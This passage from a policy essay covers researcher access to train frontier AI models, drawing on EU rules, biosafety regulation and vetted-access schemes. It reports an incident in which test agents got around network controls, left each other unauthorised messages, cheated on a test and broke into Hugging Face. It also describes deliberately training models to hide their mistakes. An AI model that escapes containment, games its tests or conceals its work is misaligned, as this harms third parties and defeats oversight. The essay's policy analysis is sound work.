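Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission distinguishes vetted researchers' access from the data that providers must give the coordinator or the European Commission so they can check compliance with the DSA. Article 40(3) also lets these authorities require a provider to explain how it designs and tests its algorithmic systems and how they work. An explanation of why ChatGPT prefers certain sources could be more useful than a million log entries, but Article 40(3) gives researchers no right to request or see it.

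Article 92 of the AI Act gets closer to the model itself. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to check the developer's compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts as evaluators and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. An evaluator might well want to fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities reappear, though Article 92 doesn't mention fine-tuning. Even if the Commission obtained that access, the experts would be working on its behalf, and academics can't use Article 92 to apply for access for their own experiments.

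The two laws also use "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA, it covers harm from a large online service to things such as rights, elections and health. In the AI Act, it concerns the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. A law firm warns on Mondaq that the DSA's duties, including researcher access, "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act. This is awkward for safety researchers because their right to data comes from the DSA, which was written for online services. The AI Act deals with dangerous models but reserves access for officials and the experts they appoint.

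### After the January deadline

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that OpenAI risks fines if it doesn't comply with the stricter rules. OpenAI could still challenge the designation in court, and the untested definition of a search engine would be an obvious ground.

If the Irish regulator met its deadline, a researcher who applied for internal data on the first working day of January might wait until about the end of April for a decision. Penalties would take much longer. The Commission fined Temu, a shopping platform, for failing to assess the risks of illegal products almost exactly two years after designating it. On the same timetable, a first fine against OpenAI would come in August 2028, by which time the model that researchers had asked about would probably be gone.

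Other AI assistants could follow ChatGPT onto the list. The analysis on Mondaq advises any service with web search and many European users to start preparing now, and the Commission has promised not to hesitate to designate services that pass the threshold. An assistant inside a designated service may not need its own designation. For example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 as part of its supervision of X. A developer that sells its models mainly to businesses could stay below 45 million monthly users, however capable those models are, and Article 40 would then give researchers no right to its data.

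## Where privacy-driven access differs from hazard-driven access

The EU's access rules, like those of the census facilities, largely protect people whose records a researcher might expose. An AI developer can object that its main worry is that someone who trains its model might make something dangerous. If so, a programme that copied the older rules unchanged would be designed to prevent privacy breaches rather than the harm the developer is worried about.

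### Revealing facts and creating capabilities

Census files already contain confidential details, such as a firm's revenue, and the harm comes from disclosing them. Training a model, by contrast, can produce an ability, or a willingness to help, that the original model lacked. OpenAI further trained its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security professionals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the general model completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests in the company's own test, and the specialised model completed 95.0%. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

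Much alignment research doesn't involve a dangerous subject. A team might train a model to flatter its users, favour one brand or sound confident when it should express doubt, then study whether anyone can detect or reverse the change. The resulting model would be a worse assistant, but probably no more useful to an attacker. Since training can have side effects, the developer should still run its usual safety tests on each tuned model before anyone uses it.

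A dangerous model is also easier to deal with than a disclosed secret, as long as every copy stays on the developer's machines.

### When a summary is still dangerous

Publishing only the average wage across 1,000 factories protects each factory's data, but averaging the results of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model doesn't remove the hazard and may even show an attacker which method works best.

Researchers can often separate a finding from the dangerous details, though. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 serious flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, but it didn't name the system. A count like this can inform the public about a hazard without helping anyone exploit it. OpenAI described a flaw in the Chrome browser in more detail, after Google had fixed it. Details of a software flaw become less dangerous once users install the fix, but details of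 a dangerous pathogen may never become safe to publish.

Output review therefore works for both kinds of risk, provided that subject specialists review the hazardous work. In some hazardous projects, the method is itself the main finding, so the programme may have to delay or prevent publication. Economists using census data seldom have this problem, because they can usually publish their main results after removing anything confidential.

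### Hazard has no agreed unit

Differential privacy gives a provider a numerical measure of privacy loss that it can add up across data releases, but developers rate hazard in broad levels. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity. It rated that model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. There is no known number of "High" results that would amount to a "Critical" one.

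Individual tests produce numbers, but each measures something narrow. The 95.0% figure shows how often GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, not how much damage it could do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, which asked models to find software flaws and write reports on them. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

Access can work without a unit of risk. Statistical agencies shared confidential data long before anyone could calculate a privacy loss, and the FSRDCs still rely heavily on minimum counts and reviewers' judgement. But without a unit, an AI programme can't easily tell when small risks add up. For example, ten teams could each publish a harmless part of a dangerous method. Someone at the intermediary should therefore keep a record of what all the teams have released and compare each new request with it.

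### Models that act on other systems

Unlike census records in a secure room, an AI model that can run code may find a way out of its environment by itself, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

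The incident matters for training access because similar behaviour had appeared during training. Agents (copies of a model working on tasks) began leaving each other unauthorised messages in a training run on 12 May, and two weeks later one of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how serious the signs were. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its tests, and within days the agents found another way out. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on the company's technical report, says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

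The design of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. An outside team could create the same conditions by accident, so a programme should check whether a model can abandon a task and whether the run stops after a set time.

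Still, the incident is a reason to contain models, not to refuse all training. A tuned model that can only write text to an auditor can't break into another company by itself. Keeping academics out wouldn't have prevented the incident, since it happened in OpenAI's own tests. A developer that has failed to contain its own models has good reason to be cautious about hosting other people's experiments. But OpenAI says it is creating more isolated environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. Outside teams could work in the same environments.

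### What the developer could lose

A study that finds a fault in a Census Bureau survey may embarrass the bureau, but the bureau has no product to defend. An AI developer could lose customers over a similar finding, and it also has trade secrets to protect. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports more attempts to distil its models, which means training another model to imitate them.

This difference weakens the comparison with the census much more than the one with social media. Facebook and X also had products and secrets to protect, and the EU responded by limiting the grounds on which a platform can object. A developer that cites hazard has a more persuasive objection, because it can say that explaining its refusal would reveal something dangerous, and sometimes that will be true. The panel members who may inspect the developer's systems in confidence should therefore also judge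 whether the danger is real.

A developer that invites outside scrutiny can still limit it, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes most of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, as well as the warning signs in May. OpenAI disclosed these events itself, and it had said in July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms and scope of their work, so readers could see the limit. But the company still chose it. In a training programme, the intermediary should set the scope of any investigation into a failure.

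Compute is a smaller obstacle. Copying data takes few resources, while each training run occupies machines that the developer could use for customers, but developers find resources for outside work they value. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people defending essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project (*Expanding support for scientists*). That is more than twice the assumed cost of the small study in the earlier calculation, although the credits are for using models, not training them.

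### How the US controls dangerous pathogens

The federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use and transfer biological agents and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The CDC runs it for public health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service runs it for agriculture. Like training access, it is meant to let legitimate research continue on something that could cause mass harm.

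Laboratories must register, and the government does a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. Each laboratory also has a responsible official, whom the programme approves after the Attorney General's assessment. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires this official to have authority to act for the organisation, be physically present and ensure that every registered space is inspected every year.

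The Federal Select Agent Program published these figures for 2024:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230, of which 36% were academic |
| Active security risk assessments of individuals | 8,902 |
| Individuals denied access | 18 |
| Government inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | None |
| Reported losses | 9, of which 8 were record-keeping problems and the laboratory recovered the other |
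| Reported releases | 273, none of which caused illness, death or spread outside the laboratory |

The 18 denials don't show how well the screening works, because people who expect to fail may never apply, and some dangerous people may pass. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before he could stand trial. Congress tightened the rules after the attacks, but a background check is still weak protection against a trusted scientist with a clean record.

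Accidents are far more common than theft. The 273 reports of releases come to more than one per registered organisation, though many were probably minor. In 2015 the US military discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for years that its staff thought they had killed. More reliable testing of the samples might have prevented this, but stricter screening of staff would not have.

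The programme's oversight has had problems too. An internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, called for faster inspection reports and found that laboratories had no standard way to identify their riskiest activities. Reporting is now reasonably prompt. In 2025 the programme issued 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

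Several of the Federal Select Agent Program's rules would suit training access. The programme applies stricter requirements to "Tier 1" agents, which pose the greatest risk if misused. It also grades violations, and the most serious can immediately stop some or all of a laboratory's work, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. Proposed changes in the Federal Register (2024) would require people to report select agents they discover. An AI team that unexpectedly finds a dangerous capability should also have to report it, but the report shouldn't automatically end the team's project.

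An important obstacle to copying the programme is that it regulates a list of known agents, whereas nobody can list every dangerous model that training might produce. An AI programme would have to classify experiments before anyone knows their results, then review those classifications after testing the models.

### Vetted users of restricted AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some users capabilities they withhold from the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted users get Mythos. This lets Anthropic keep safeguards for most customers and relax some of them for security and biology researchers.

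The cybersecurity scheme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Finding and confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
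| Default limit on users | None for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Main checks | Identity, security controls and a description of the work | Also evidence of professional testing and staff background checks | Also authorisation to test critical systems and an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic gives organisations access to a lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for a higher one. A programme for training access should do the same, so that a team can start its harmless experiments while reviewers examine the difficult ones.

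Other parts of the scheme would work less well for alignment researchers. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recognised accreditation or a record of finding software flaws. An excellent researcher who studies deception in AI models may have neither. Anthropic also requires data retention by default to monitor for misuse, and it may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Those terms are more of a problem for a researcher testing Anthropic's claims than for a firm testing its own network.

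National security also affects who gets access. Anthropic's reasons for refusing an applicant include the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel access. Approved users may also lose access for political reasons. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. A programme for hazardous training could face similar interruptions, which the developer could not prevent by contract.

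OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions for defensive work, and Red offers specialised models for offensive testing. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, restricts what users may do and requires legal attestations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys. In an earlier statement of its principles, OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets access.

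The checks can be light. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). The completion rate in OpenAI's test of advanced requests was a poor guide to how much a user with Blue access could do. Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, which might make a light check seem proportionate, but Justicz used it to find, in two hours, a severe flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it.

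Both developers have been more cautious about biology. In August 2026 Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development queries. According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, the company later loosened its safeguards for ordinary questions but kept restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos through a separate verification programme. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI limits its scheme to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their governance, biosafety and security.

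About 200 groups had access to Mythos by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and OpenAI counts "thousands" of cybersecurity professionals in Daybreak. The published rules for these schemes don't include training, but a developer that lets thousands of people use its models to look for software flaws would find it hard to argue that training a model to favour one brand is too dangerous for a vetted academic.

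Vetting has also failed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source and documents, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Vetting users is little help if other people can get in without being vetted. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

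### Tiers for training access

The developers' tiers depend mainly on what users want to do. For training, the tier should also depend on what the tuned model can access. A model trained to hide information is less risky if it can only answer questions than if it can run code.

| | Low hazard | Moderate hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A model that covertly favours one brand | A coding agent that conceals its mistakes | A study of offensive hacking or dangerous biology |
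| What the model can reach | Nothing outside the conversation | Isolated test systems | Isolated test systems under continuous monitoring |
| People | Identity check | Also a named person responsible for containment | Also a background investigation and relevant expertise |
| Safety tests | After training | During and after training | Before, during and after training |
| Output review | Quick check of results | Review of transcripts and methods | Review by subject specialists, who may withhold methods |

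The tiers would spare most alignment studies the slowest checks. Reviewers will still misclassify some projects, because the same experiment can look harmless to an economist and worrying to a biologist. Applicants also have a reason to understate the danger of their work. The intermediary should decide the tier from the training files, the model's tools and the safety tests, not from the project's title. If a tuned model proves more dangerous than expected, only that model should move to a higher tier.

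Personal accountability remains useful in all three tiers, but it does less than an oath like the Census Bureau's does for confidential records. The threat of a penalty may stop a researcher from stealing a model, but it doesn't deter a model from acting in ways nobody intended. The responsible official in the pathogen programme is a better precedent. For moderate and high hazards, each project should have someone with the authority to stop a run at once, and everyone involved should know to report strange behaviour to that person. With this arrangement, someone might have connected the warning signs at OpenAI sooner.

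*Illustration.* The panel puts 19 of the team's 20 runs in the low tier because those models will only answer auditors' questions. It puts the twentieth in the moderate tier because the nonprofit researcher wants to train a coding agent to hide its mistakes. For that run, the developer provides an isolated test system, and the professor becomes responsible for stopping the run if something goes wrong. The other 19 runs start without waiting for these arrangements. After training, the developer's safety tests show that one of the product-steering models now answers some dangerous requests. The panel moves that model to a higher tier, and the auditors continue with the other 18 while specialists check whether it is safe to examine.
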